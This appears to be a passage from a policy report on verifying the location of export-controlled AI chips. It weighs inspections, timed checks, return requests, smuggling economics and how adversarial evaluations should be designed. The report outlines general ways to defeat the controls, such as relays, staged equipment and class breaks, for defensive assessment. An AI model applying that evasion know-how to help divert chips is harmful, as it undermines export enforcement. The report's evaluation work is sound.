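In a working data centre, an inspector can use a landmark to test whether another device can answer for a chip. The inspector chooses a chip, watches it answer the landmark, and then disconnects it. If the landmark still receives valid replies, another device must have the key. A well-prepared operator might stop the other device replying in time, so the inspector should choose the chip and the moment without warning.

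Inspectors also need to know which chips a site should have. Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS has records of shipments, but these are cumulative and don't show what a site holds today. Export rules generally don't require owners to keep inventory logs, although they do for data centres with a special authorisation to receive chips, which must also report twice a year. Without such records, an inspector who finds 800 genuine chips can't tell that there used to be 1,000. A visit can still reveal an obvious mismatch, such as a building too small for the number of chips the customer bought.

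### Which checks cover for one another?

Avellar and Grunewald rate each check by how reliably it would catch three kinds of adversary: well-funded buyers with links to a state, companies that buy through shells or intermediaries, and brokers set up to supply forbidden customers. A check rated "high" would be hard for all three to evade. A check rated "medium" provides meaningful assurance, but a sophisticated adversary could get around it.

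| Check | Rating | Main gaps | What can cover them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site visit | High | Staged equipment, and anything that happens between visits | A signed reply from a running chip, and timing between visits |
| Video inspection | Medium | Staged or artificial footage | Unpredictable instructions, and some visits in person |
| Random return request | High | Every chip that nobody asks for | Timing, which covers all connected chips |
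| Timing | High | Silent chips, copied keys and short relays | Site visits and return requests |

The ratings come from the two authors' judgement, not from tests. The "High" for timing seems generous, because the same paper lists several ways to evade timed checks, including unusually fast connections and control of a landmark. By the paper's own definitions, "Medium" might fit better until someone has tried to defeat a timed check in the field. The "High" for site visits seems to assume that inspectors switch equipment on, since a visit limited to reading labels would hardly deserve that rating.

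Inspecting a data centre by video is cheaper than travelling to it, but AI can now generate convincing live video of a compliant one. Avellar and Grunewald suggest several defences. An auditor can give unscripted instructions, such as asking staff to open a particular rack or hold up a code. Fixed cameras can sign their footage and be placed in view of one another, so that anyone who tampers with one is filmed by another. These measures make footage harder to fake, but genuine footage of a replica would still be misleading. The auditor should therefore also send a challenge to a chip while it is on camera and check the response.

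Under a return request, the owner has 24 to 48 hours to send a particular chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. The deadline is meant to show that the chip was already in the country, so it works only if bringing the chip back from a forbidden country would take longer. The staff who receive the chip also have to recognise replicas and swapped serial numbers. Checking the chip's key would be more convincing, but the office would need a server to run the chip in. Avellar and Grunewald propose starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia, and lending owners a replacement while their chip is away.

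Return requests are a poor way to search a whole fleet. In the illustrative fleet of 100,000 chips, requesting 1,000 at random would have only about a 40 percent chance of including any of the 50 diverted chips. It would also remove more than twice as many chips as the 450 that owners would replace for faults in a year, so it would not be the small extra burden that Avellar and Grunewald expect. But if the 50 missing chips all belonged to one customer with 500, requesting 30 chips from that customer would have about a 96 percent chance of including a missing one.

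Timing can identify a customer with missing chips, at least if those chips reply late or not at all. CSET compared timing with physical inspections and found timing more cost-effective. It thinks the best system would probably combine timing with a small number of inspections.

If verifiers inspected only after an alarm, an operator who defeated the timed check without raising one would never be inspected. Some inspections and return requests therefore have to be random. They also provide the only direct estimate of how often the timed check is wrong. If inspectors visit 100 randomly chosen sites that passed every remote check and find chips missing at two, the verifier can estimate that chips are missing at about 2% of passing sites.

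Checks of registered sites also reveal little about unregistered ones. Avellar and Grunewald write that the International Atomic Energy Agency's heavy reliance on inspecting nuclear facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency then began to consider a much wider range of information about each country. A chip verifier would similarly need sales records, customs data and informants to find chips missing from its register.

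### Correct location, unknown user

All of these checks can work perfectly while a forbidden customer rents the chips remotely. *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, a Tech Policy Press opinion article against the bill, points out that a GPU in Singapore could be serving a US company or an intermediary with ties to China.

Remote use may be legal. According to Avellar and Grunewald, US export rules did not directly regulate access to chips through the cloud as of July 2026. BIS could restrict such access as a condition of an export licence, and some services to foreign military-intelligence or weapons programmes already needed permission. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS broader powers. Until the rules change, many remote customers whom the US government would prefer to exclude are breaking no rule, so a verifier would have no violation to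 report.

To find out who benefits from a chip, a verifier has to examine the buyer and the buyer's customers. AI Frontiers cites a Bloomberg report that smugglers sent more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company over six months. A verifier might question such a purchase after comparing the order with the buyer's line of business. But Avellar and Grunewald rate such comparisons "Low" because a sophisticated buyer can set up or acquire a company that would plausibly need the chips.

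They rate audits of cloud providers "Medium". For each customer, an auditor would estimate the total computing supplied from the provider's logs and bills:

operations = peak operations per second × share of peak used × seconds × number of chips

For example, 1,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second each would perform about 10²⁴ operations if they ran at 40 percent of that speed for 30 days. The auditor could compare that total with a legal limit or with the customer's stated purpose. But the provider supplies the logs, and a customer could stay under the limit by dividing its work among several providers. Avellar and Grunewald therefore think providers would need to share information about their customers, as banks do to detect fraud. Even sharing information would not catch every dangerous use, because some weapons research may need too little computing to stand out.

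## What would it cost to defeat a control on thousands of chips?

The Chip Security Act would require Commerce to estimate what it costs to get around a control at scale. A short formula is enough to start with:

cost per chip = *R* / *N* + *w* + *p* × *L*

Here *R* is the one-off cost of finding a method, *N* is the number of chips the attacker uses it on, *w* is the cost of the work on each chip, *p* is the chance of being caught, and *L* is the loss per chip if that happens.

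A defeat can also have side effects that cost money. The chip may run more slowly, or its owner may have to avoid firmware updates that would restore the control. The owner may also lose the maker's support, but Nvidia says it already provides no service or support for smuggled systems, according to the Miami Herald's *Nvidia's $1 million problem is getting worse in China*. Owners in China also have alternatives. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) found independent repair shops there that salvage parts from the dead boards of banned GPUs. Commerce should count only what the control adds to these costs and to *p*, because smugglers already risk prison without it.

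Attackers will also choose the cheapest route. If a smuggler can unplug the servers and ship them before anyone investigates, it doesn't matter that breaking the firmware would cost $5 million. The May 2025 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives covers such routes by including ways to "otherwise circumvent" a control as well as ways to tamper with it.

### Two invented cases

Suppose an attacker wants to defeat a control on 10,000 chips. The attack costs in both cases are invented.

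In the first case, the attacker spends $5 million finding a class break and then $500 applying it to each chip. Spread over 10,000 chips, the research adds another $500 per chip, so the total is $1,000 per chip, or $10 million overall, before any penalties.

In the second case, every chip needs $20,000 of laboratory work, and that cost does not fall as the attacker works on more chips. The attacker pays at least $200 million in total.

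The class break is 20 times cheaper for 10,000 chips, but for fewer than about 257 chips the laboratory work is cheaper, even though it costs so much more per chip. (This ignores the cost of developing the laboratory method, which would lower that number.)

The side effects of a cheap attack can cost much more than the attack itself. If the class break made a chip 5 percent slower, a buyer who had paid $375,000 for it would lose about $18,750 worth of computing. A tester who recorded only working hours and equipment would miss most of the cost.

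### What a smuggled chip sells for

Buyers in China have recently paid, or at least been asked to pay, about that much. The price there of a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips was about 4 million yuan in late 2025, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia B300 servers sell for $1 million in China* (2026), which gives a US price of around $550,000. Pan, Mo and Chen reported for Reuters in April 2026 that the price in China had reached about 7 million yuan, or $1 million. By June it was above 8 million yuan. In early December, Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, put it at about 22 million yuan, or $3 million.

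The table compares the two invented attacks with the gap between the Chinese price and a US price of $550,000.

| Date | Server price in China | Gap per chip | Class break, $1,000 | Laboratory work, $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | About $570,000 | $2,700 | 37% of the gap | Over 700% |
| April 2026 | $1 million | $56,000 | 2% | 36% |
| June 2026 | $1.1 million | $69,000 | 1.5% | 29% |
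| December 2026 | $3 million | $306,000 | 0.3% | 7% |

A year ago, laboratory work at $20,000 per chip would have cost a reseller far more than the gap. The same work on the same chip would now cost less than 10 percent of the gap.

US prices are uncertain, which affects the first row most. TechSpot's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* gives about $400,000, which would make the late-2025 gap about $21,000 per chip, just enough to pay for the laboratory work. Freedom Bunker gives $770,000 to $1.2 million for December. That range mostly explains why Freedom Bunker puts the markup at 2.5 to 4 times, while *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) puts it at five to six times. But even at a US price of $1.2 million, the December gap is $225,000 per chip, and the laboratory work would cost only 9 percent of that.

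Not all of the gap is profit, because brokers, freight companies and people who produce false paperwork take a share, and some shipments fail. The highest prices may not be real. The Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China* reports that nobody has independently verified the online listings, and that some sellers may be middlemen or scammers.

Older deals had much smaller margins. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) collects alleged smuggling cases from indictments and news investigations. In one, about 2,000 chips with a manufacturer's price of $50 million sold for $103 million, a gap of about $26,500 per chip. In another, 4,800 chips priced at $180 million sold for $230 million, a gap of about $10,400 per chip. Laboratory work at $20,000 per chip would have used up three quarters of the first gap and cost nearly twice the second, while the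 class break would have been affordable in both cases.

The same collection gives a rough idea of what the chips cost before resale. Two cases work out to $25,000 per H100. The Super Micro case involves $2.5 billion of servers and about 80,000 chips, or around $31,000 per chip. These prices are weak evidence because many of the chip counts are approximate, and Epoch AI may have calculated some of them from the dollar values. According to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer*, prosecutors have not proved the $2.5 billion allegation in court.

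In the earlier example, a reseller made a profit of $5,000 on each of 600 chips, too little to cover the $5 million cost of defeating the control. At December's prices, the reseller would probably earn many times that per chip and could easily pay for the defeat.

Prices rose partly because enforcement improved. Pan and colleagues' sources said a crackdown on smuggling had dried up supply. In November, a new US rule also began requiring data centres to get government approval before giving Chinese AI companies access to large groups of advanced chips, according to the Hindustan Times. The rule ended much of the legal renting that was still possible in July, which left smuggled hardware as one of the few substitutes.

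A location control that worked would probably push prices up further and make more expensive attacks worthwhile. Commerce therefore has to compare the cost of a defeat with both the premium on the day of its report and its estimate of the premium once the control is in force.

A state or an AI company that wants to use the chips itself may not care about resale prices. Renting one B300 in the United States costs $7.19 an hour, according to Freedom Bunker, so $20,000 would pay for about 116 days. That sum would add little to the cost of a chip that someone expects to run for years.

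### How many chips share the research cost

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. An H100-equivalent measures computing power, so one newer chip can count as several. The formula uses the number of physical chips, because an attacker has to apply the method to each one. Epoch AI's median estimate is 466,000 physical chips in total, with a range of 211,000 to about 1.1 million. Its median for 2025 alone is 280,000.

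Other estimates broadly agree, but they are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a US think tank, estimated 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips for 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents in total, but it started from the CNAS figure. Epoch AI also borrowed part of the CNAS method.

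Trade records provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The difference is consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips but doesn't prove smuggling.

Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That is compatible with Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling, which is about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power but roughly a third of China's.

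The cost model depends less on the total than on how many chips a single method reaches. CNAS and Epoch AI generally assume that one seller moves between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. Research costing $5 million adds about $24,500 per chip if spread over 204 chips, and $417 if spread over 12,000. If every smuggler in Epoch AI's 2025 estimate shared the method, it would add $18 per chip. The invented case of 10,000 chips is near the top of the single-seller range, so a tester who used only that number would make the control look weaker against small smugglers than it is.

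Even so, small-scale smugglers might pay for the class break at current prices. With a gap of $306,000 per chip, it pays for itself after 17 chips, just over two servers' worth. With the $10,400 gap from the older deal, it would take 505 chips.

### What the attack itself would cost

The 2025 attacks on server processors needed at most about $1,000 of equipment, but they did not obtain a GPU's own key, so that figure is not an estimate of the cost of defeating a location control.

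Equipment may also be a small part of the research cost. Ten specialists at an assumed $300,000 each would cost $3 million a year, far more than a $1,000 device. Cheap equipment matters more for the work on each chip, because it lets many people repeat an attack in ordinary workshops.

The cost per chip of a laboratory attack is the hourly rate times the number of hours. Commerce could ask specialist laboratories to quote a rate, but nobody appears to have published how many hours the work would take on a modern AI GPU. At an assumed $400 an hour, $20,000 pays for 50 hours. A 500-hour attack would cost $200,000 per chip, about two thirds of the December gap.

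The laboratory might also ruin some chips. Suppose it ruined one for every four it successfully altered, and each chip had cost about $69,000, an eighth of the $550,000 server price. Adding a quarter of the cost of a ruined chip and of the work wasted on it would raise the cost of each successful alteration from $20,000 to about $42,000.

Smuggling cases can't be used to estimate the research cost, the hours per chip or the share of chips ruined, because the smugglers had no mandatory chip control to defeat. Public evidence on prices and volumes is much better. A test could measure the hours per chip and the share ruined directly, but it could put only an upper limit on the research cost, since someone else might find a cheaper method.

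### The price of being caught

Epoch AI assumes that 10 to 80 percent of smuggled computing power is eventually discovered, with a median of 25 percent. This is an informed guess, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

If a smuggler had a 25 percent chance of losing $69,000 per chip, the expected loss would be about $17,000 per chip, or 17 times the cost of the hypothetical class break. A control that doubled the chance of being caught would add another $17,000. When an attack is cheap, the risk of being caught may therefore deter smugglers far more than the technical difficulty does.

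But it's unclear what the loss would be. Investigators often discover a diversion after the chips have arrived and the buyer has paid, so the smuggler may lose no chips. The loss is then a fine, a prison sentence or the end of a business, which are hard to express in dollars per chip. US authorities have charged 17 people in six investigations, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Sellers inside China risk much less because, as Epoch AI points out, selling the chips there is legal. A single value of *L* would not distinguish the exporter who takes the risk from the seller who collects much of the premium.

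A control that mainly raises the chance of detection could still be good value. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing firmware for timed location checks would cost under $1 million, and that the landmark servers would cost no more than $12.5 million a year. Together, that is about the US price of 200 B300 chips, excluding the cost of investigations and the cost to honest operators.

### Why the estimate goes out of date

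Most of the research cost disappears once somebody publishes or sells a working method, as in the earlier reseller example. In the invented class break example, a seller with 10,000 chips would then save half the total cost, and one with 204 chips would save about 98 percent.

A repair has the opposite effect, because attackers have to find a new method for the repaired chips. It also spreads the original research cost over fewer chips. If the maker fixed the flaw after an attacker had used it on 2,000 chips, and the rest of the planned 10,000 arrived repaired, defeating the control on those 2,000 would have cost $3,000 per chip instead of $1,000. However, the repair would not affect chips already diverted, since their owners can decline the update.

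AI systems that find software flaws could reduce the research cost and the expertise an attacker needs. If they cut the cost of finding the class break from $5 million to $500,000, the total cost per chip would fall from $1,000 to $550 for a seller with 10,000 chips, and from about $25,000 to about $3,000 for a seller with 204. Small smugglers would gain the most because they have the fewest chips to spread the research cost over. The chipmaker can use the same systems to look for flaws before it releases its firmware, so new products could become easier or harder to defeat. Chips already in use are more exposed, because an attacker can keep searching their old firmware with better tools every year.

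Evaluations of how well AI systems hack software are relevant to the class break but much less so to the laboratory case. A system that can find a flaw in code can't necessarily open a chip's package, keep the silicon working and read a key from it. AI might help a laboratory interpret its measurements, but the laboratory would still need the instruments and people to handle 10,000 chips one at a time. The laboratory cost of $20,000 per chip would therefore probably fall more slowly than the $5 million cost of the class break.

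## What would a credible evaluation contain?

Few groups have tried to defeat security devices as persistently as the Vulnerability Assessment Team, which worked at Los Alamos and later Argonne, both US national laboratories. The team studied tamper-evident seals, which are far simpler than AI chips, but both devices spend months with a party who may want to cheat before a verifier has to decide whether to trust their evidence.

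An early study, *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals*, reports that quick, low-tech methods defeated all 79 seals examined, some of which were used or considered for nuclear security. Price was a poor guide to security, and small, cheap changes would have greatly improved many of the seals. Johnston and Garcia's *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals* reports 289 successful attacks on 198 designs. Argonne National Laboratory's *Defeating Existing Tamper-Indicating Seals* reports on 244 seals, about 19 percent of which played a role in nuclear safeguards.

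Seals can still be useful despite these results. Los Alamos National Laboratory stressed that a security programme has not necessarily failed when one seal is defeated. Johnston (2005), in *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals*, compares an assessment to an IQ test, which nobody passes or fails, and says that an assessment that finds no weaknesses is worthless. That may be too strict for an AI chip, because a competent team could run out of money before it got through the packaging. In that case, reporting a "pass" would not be enough, and the team would have to show how hard it had tried.

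### The system and its claims

Johnston and Garcia write that a seal is no better than its "use protocol", meaning everything people do with it from purchase to disposal, including how inspectors interpret what they see. An evaluation of a chip control should therefore cover the chip and its firmware, the server software, the landmark servers, the register, and the staff who read alarms and visit sites. Johnston advises assessors to talk to junior staff, because managers and manufacturers often have unrealistic ideas about how people use a device.

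The evaluator then needs claims that a test could show to be false. The committee's version of the Chip Security Act, as Rehman quotes it, requires reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable", and hardly any test result could contradict a claim to have met that requirement. A test could contradict the claims in the table, though the numbers in them are examples that a regulator would replace with its own.

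| Claim | Test | What disproves it |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier flags a chip within seven days of a 1,000 km move | Blind field trial | More than 1 percent of moved chips go unflagged |
| An inspector visits within 30 days if a chip falls silent without explanation | Blind field trial | The visit is late, or the inspector accepts a replica |
| A team with $2 million and six months cannot make another device answer for a chip | Laboratory attack | One success |
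| Repeating any known defeat costs at least $20,000 per chip | A second team follows the first team's instructions | The second team does it for less |
| An outsider who takes over a landmark server cannot run software on a customer's machine | Attack on the verifier's systems | One success |

Each claim also needs exact definitions. The seven days should start when the chip leaves its site. If they started when a moved chip reconnected, an operator could leave it offline in a lorry for a month and the claim would still hold. "Flags" should mean that a person has opened a case, because a warning in a log has no effect if nobody reads it.

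### Attackers, documents and chips to destroy

The sponsor should fix the attackers' resources before testing starts so that nobody can reduce them later to fit the results. The figures below are planning assumptions for three of the four attackers a control may face.

| Attacker | Time | Budget, excluding chips | Chips to use up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reseller | Two months | $500,000 | 20 |
| Cloud operator | Six months | $2 million | 50 |
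| Well-funded company | One year | $20 million | 100 |

O'Gara and colleagues think controls may also have to resist states. An ordinary evaluation cannot reproduce the insiders, stolen designs and years of effort a state could use, so evaluators should not grade resistance to states unless an intelligence service or national laboratory has taken part.

The chips are a large expense. Johnston and Garcia say that sponsors often gave them one seal and wanted it back undamaged, but the most effective assessments need dozens or hundreds of samples. At $69,000 each, roughly the US price of a B300, the 170 chips in the table would cost $11.7 million. That is almost all of the $12 million that the Congressional Budget Office expects BIS to spend on the Act through 2031. Commerce could ask the maker to supply chips at cost, including some that are too slow to sell but have working security circuits.

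All the teams should get the design documents, because testers have months while an attacker may have years, and the documents make up for some of the difference. The report should still record what inside information each attack used, so that readers can judge whether a reseller could have carried out the attack without it.

The design review should come first, while the maker can still change the design. Johnston complains that sponsors more often brought his team a seal that was already in production or ready for it. His team's method has 12 steps. The assessors learn how people really use the device, experiment with it, and collect ideas for attacks without criticising any. They then rank the ideas, develop the best ones partway, judge which are feasible, and devise countermeasures. In the last four steps, they perfect and demonstrate the attacks, then rigorously test both the attacks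 and the countermeasures.

Sponsors rarely pay for those four steps, which are expensive and make security managers uncomfortable. For AI chips, the steps would also produce the figures needed for a cost estimate, so the contract should fund them from the start.

Johnston also recommends examining simple attacks first because they are usually enough. A laboratory that started by opening the chip might spend its whole budget without discovering that the verifier accepts an emailed photograph as proof of location. His team included an artist and a former car-body repairer as well as physicists, and a chip team might similarly benefit from someone who has worked in freight.

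### A blind field trial

A credible evaluation would include a blind trial, because a laboratory test can't show how the verifier's staff would react in an ordinary week. In a blind trial, a coordinator moves some chips and silences others without telling the staff which chips or when. The secrecy matters because, as Johnston and Garcia explain, managers often sent their best inspectors to announced tests of seals, and those inspectors were on high alert and often departed from their usual routine.

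A trial might last a year and cover sites in several permitted countries, with about six events a week. In some, the coordinator would drive a server to another approved site 1,000 km away. In others, the coordinator would switch chips off or use a method the laboratory had developed for defeating the controls. Some events should be innocent, such as a real repair, so that the verifier can't do well by treating everything unusual as a diversion. A few senior officials would need to know about the trial to prevent a criminal investigation of the wrong people.

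The coordinator also needs an independent record of where the chips went. Hidden trackers like those US authorities have reportedly used could provide it. Crouse (2025), in *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips*, reports that some of the trackers were inside the servers and not just in the packaging. Placing them inside the servers would suit a trial better.

Moving servers is expensive mainly because they can't be rented out in transit. At the B300 rental price of $7.19 per chip-hour, an eight-chip server out of service for two weeks loses about $19,000 in rent. Moving 300 servers would cost about $5.8 million in lost rent, and moving 60 about $1.2 million. A coordinator could move 60 and simulate relays at other sites by adding known delays, as long as the report kept the simulated results separate from those for the moved servers.

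CSET recommends that regulators first let each company choose how to verify chips' locations, then decide after a testing period whether to mandate one method. That period would be a good time for a common blind trial. Without one, each company would probably report results from tests that suited its own method.

### What a clean result can show

A verifier that catches all 300 chips in a trial could still have a miss rate above zero. If it missed one chip in 200 on average, it would still catch all 300 about 22 percent of the time.

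The usual upper limit is the miss rate *p* at which *n* trials would produce no misses only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

For 300 trials, *p* is just under 1 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer unless there are very few trials.

| Independent trials without a miss | Upper limit on the miss rate, with 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
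| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One miss in 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6 percent.

The trials have to be independent. If the coordinator moved 300 chips in ten lorries, and the verifier always caught or missed all the chips in a lorry, there would be only ten results, and the limit would be 26 percent.

The limit also applies only to the methods tested, in the proportions tested. Suppose the testers used ten methods 30 times each. If nine never work and the tenth works one time in ten, the average miss rate is 1 percent. A smuggler who knew this would use only the tenth method and succeed ten times as often as the average suggests. With only 30 results per method, the limit for any one method is 9.5 percent even if it never worked in the trial. An eleventh method, which nobody tried, might work every time. Real attackers choose their method, practise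 on their own chips and wait for a good moment, so their attempts are not a random sample.

Johnston and Garcia admit that an assessment has no clear end point, because nobody can tell when the best attacks have been found. A second team working separately can help estimate how many remain. Suppose the first team finds 12 defeats, the second finds 10, and six are on both lists. The first team found 60 percent of the second team's defeats, so it may have found about 60 percent of all defeats, which would make the total 20. The teams found 16 between them, so about four would remain undiscovered. This estimate is probably too low, because both teams are likely to miss the most difficult defeats, and a state would have the patience to look for them.

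### When neither side trusts the equipment

For export controls, one government can choose the test and the testers. Under a treaty, the host would worry that the inspectors' device will record its secrets, and the inspectors would worry that the host has altered the device to give false readings.

The United States and the Soviet Union faced this problem with the 1987 INF Treaty, which banned a class of land-based missiles. According to *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, the treaty succeeded because new hardware let the United States confirm that missiles leaving a Soviet facility complied. Work on such equipment began years before the two countries signed, partly because the equipment had to protect the inspected side's secrets. Harack and colleagues expect that AI treaties may also need purpose-built devices, which the parties might have to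 design and build together.

Rival states can share testing methods, too. In *Vulnerability Assessments of Tamper-Indicating Seals*, Johnston (2006) presented his team's work in Moscow to a joint US–Russian working group on tamper-indicating devices. Two governments may be able to agree on how to test a device even if neither will reveal every way it knows to defeat it.

One approach is to make many copies of a device from an agreed design and let each side pick some at random to take apart. If a fraction *f* of the copies has been altered and a side dismantles *n* of them, its chance of picking at least one altered copy is:

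1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If the host has altered 10 percent of the chips, the other side has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered chip by dismantling 29 chosen at random. If the host has altered 1 percent, the other side must dismantle 299 for the same chance. But if one altered chip among 10,000 is enough to compromise the system, dismantling 300 gives only a 3 percent chance of finding it.

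The formula also assumes that the examiners would recognise an alteration. Harack and colleagues say that no known technique can image all the transistors in an advanced chip without destroying it, and that nobody knows how to prove that two such chips are identical. Simpler chips, with a single layer and much larger features, can be imaged reliably. A treaty might therefore do better to put the keys and the clock on a small, simple chip, which both sides could design together and examine, than on the AI chip itself.

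### Who should do the testing?

BIS has little capacity for this work. *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, by Grunewald, reports that BIS has a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, and makes about 1,500 checks a year on the use of exported goods of every kind. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS for the 2027 fiscal year, but Avellar and Grunewald think even this would not fully close the gap. BIS would also have a conflict of interest, because its staff would probably follow up alarms and so be part of the system being tested.

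| Evaluator | Access | Skill | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | Complete for its own chips | Knows the design best | Wants to sell chips, and may oppose the rule or supply the control |
| Accredited laboratory | Depends on what the maker supplies | Strong on physical and software attacks | Wants more work from the maker |
| Government body | Can demand documents and use intelligence | Varies, but some national laboratories are excellent | May have promoted the control or may operate it |
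| Private auditor | Sites and business records | Strong on inspections, weaker on chips | Wants the audited company to hire it again |

A chipmaker can be biased for or against a control. It has a reason to call the control unreliable while it opposes the rule requiring it, but once it has to comply, it has a reason to call its own software good enough. Eastland reports that Nvidia led a lobbying effort last year to remove another chip measure, the Gain AI Act, from the defence bill.

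Companies that sell verification have a more obvious bias. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* calls the private key in an advanced chip "unextractable", and GeoComply sells location checks. An evaluator should test this claim. CSET wants a third party certified by BIS to run the landmark servers, so that companies with a stake in the results don't control the measurements.

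Grunewald proposes that importers of certain goods be required to hire an export auditor accredited by BIS. BIS would approve the auditor's plan and could penalise an auditor who failed to carry it out. Accounting firms, inspection companies, new specialists and even manufacturers could apply for accreditation. For AI chips, the auditors would make random visits, count the servers and examine a few closely. These auditors could provide staff for a field trial, but most would still need a laboratory to test the chips.

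He estimates that about 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95 percent chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months, if auditors visited larger sites more often. This would cost about $2.5 million a year, or about $3,000 per inspection, which seems low for a visit by someone who can switch on a server and check its keys. He also seems to assume that staged equipment would not fool inspectors. If it hid one in five diverted chips from every inspection, the chance of detection would fall to 76 percent. He tentatively estimates that BIS would need 6 to 14 employees to oversee the auditors, while the Congressional Budget Office expects the whole Act to require ten.

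The proposal's biggest weakness may be that importers would hire their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2012) describes a two-year experiment with 473 factories in Gujarat, India, that were subject to yearly pollution audits. About half chose and paid their auditors as usual. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund, and had an independent agency repeat some measurements without warning. In the second year, they also linked these auditors' pay to accuracy.

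Under the usual system, an audit was 29 percentage points more likely than a repeat measurement to show that a factory complied. The reforms cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, and the factories polluted less. The same auditors reported more accurately under the reformed system than under the usual one, which suggests that incentives were the main problem.

Auditors in Gujarat lied even though the state certified them, made them requalify every two years, and could strike them off for inaccurate reports. Accreditation by BIS could therefore fail too if importers still chose their auditors. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other countries or industries. But they found that auditors lied most about the pollutants most likely to bring a penalty, and the penalties for diverting chips can be severe.

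It would probably be best to split the work among several parties. Exporters could pay into a common fund, and a government body that doesn't operate the control, such as a national laboratory, could assign the laboratories and auditors. A second team would repeat some of their work without warning. The chipmaker would supply documents and samples but would have no say over who did the testing or what the report concluded.

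### Does the control create new vulnerabilities?

Critics of the Chip Security Act argue that it could make chips less secure for honest users. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that attackers could use a flaw in the control to locate or disable chips in military or other sensitive systems. Tech Policy Press also fears that tracking could reveal where sensitive sites are. The Center for AI Safety replies that software for timed checks would use attestation features already in the chips and couldn't see what the chips were computing.

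The reply is reasonable for a minimal timed check, but less so for monitoring software that also reports how busy each chip is. The fear that attackers could disable chips applies mostly to interlocks and licences, but a flaw in a control that only reports could still let an intruder into the server.

An assessor could test the critics' claim by comparing two groups of servers that are identical except that only one has the control. Outside teams would try to locate the servers, read their data, and slow or stop them, with the same time and money for each group. An attack that works only on servers with the control would confirm the claim. If the teams found no such attack, the result would have the same limits as a trial without misses. The assessor could also run the same training job on both groups to check the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's claim that controls would reduce performance.

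A separate exercise should assume that an attacker has taken over the verifier. The testers would get control of a landmark server and the register, then try to reach customers' machines from there. The register would show them where the chips were supposed to be, so the assessor should ask whether it needs such precise locations. Harack and colleagues note that less accurate location checks may reduce the danger to militaries and other sensitive users. The testers should also check whether a chip answers challenges from any computer. If it does, a stranger could time its replies from several places and estimate its location without breaking into anything.

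### Publishing the result and keeping it current

The Clipper chip, a 1993 encryption chip, gave the US government a way to read its users' messages. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, used a prototype and ordinary computers to show that users could keep the encryption while defeating the government's access. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy cites the chip and describes the flaw as allowing unauthorised access, but the case is better evidence that operators can defeat a mandated control than that such a control lets outsiders in. It also shows how briefly secrecy can protect a weak design, since the chip's encryption method was classified and the flaw still became public within about a year.

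Johnston argues that secrecy does not work as a long-term strategy. Secrecy helps for a few months while the maker repairs a flaw, but after that, an attacker with the same chips may well find it too. Publishing the attack method earlier would help attackers, but publication also puts pressure on the maker and lets other engineers check the repair.

A flaw in the chip's circuitry is harder to handle because no update can repair it. The evaluator could keep the method secret for as long as the affected chips remain valuable, but lower the control's grade immediately. Attackers could infer from the lower grade that a flaw exists, but current prices for smuggled chips already give them reason to look for one. If the grade stayed the same, a regulator might wrongly trust the control and see less reason to send inspectors.

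The evaluator should write two reports. The full report would go to the maker and senior officials, unedited by the managers whose work it criticises. The public report would leave out the methods. Johnston and Garcia recommend that the public report identify the assessors and any conflicts of interest, and state how many attacks the assessors devised and completed, and the time and cost of developing and repeating each. Outsiders could then judge how thorough the work was.

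The grade should also include the level of inspection needed to detect each defeat. Johnston and Garcia sort defeats of seals by how closely an inspector has to look, from a routine inspection to the best available forensic methods. For about 15 percent of their 289 defeats, they knew of no way to detect the attack. For a chip, the levels could be a routine remote check, a closer remote investigation, a site visit and a laboratory examination. A published result might read: "Reseller: no defeat found in two months. Cloud operator: defeated after five months, at $400 per chip; a site visit reveals it. State: not tested."

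An evaluation's result applies only to the versions tested, and it should expire after a year or so even if the controls haven't changed, because attackers' tools improve. Evaluators should count a weakness as fixed only once the repair has reached the chips. Johnston and Garcia describe managers who relaxed when they heard that a weakness had an easy fix, and then never made the fix.

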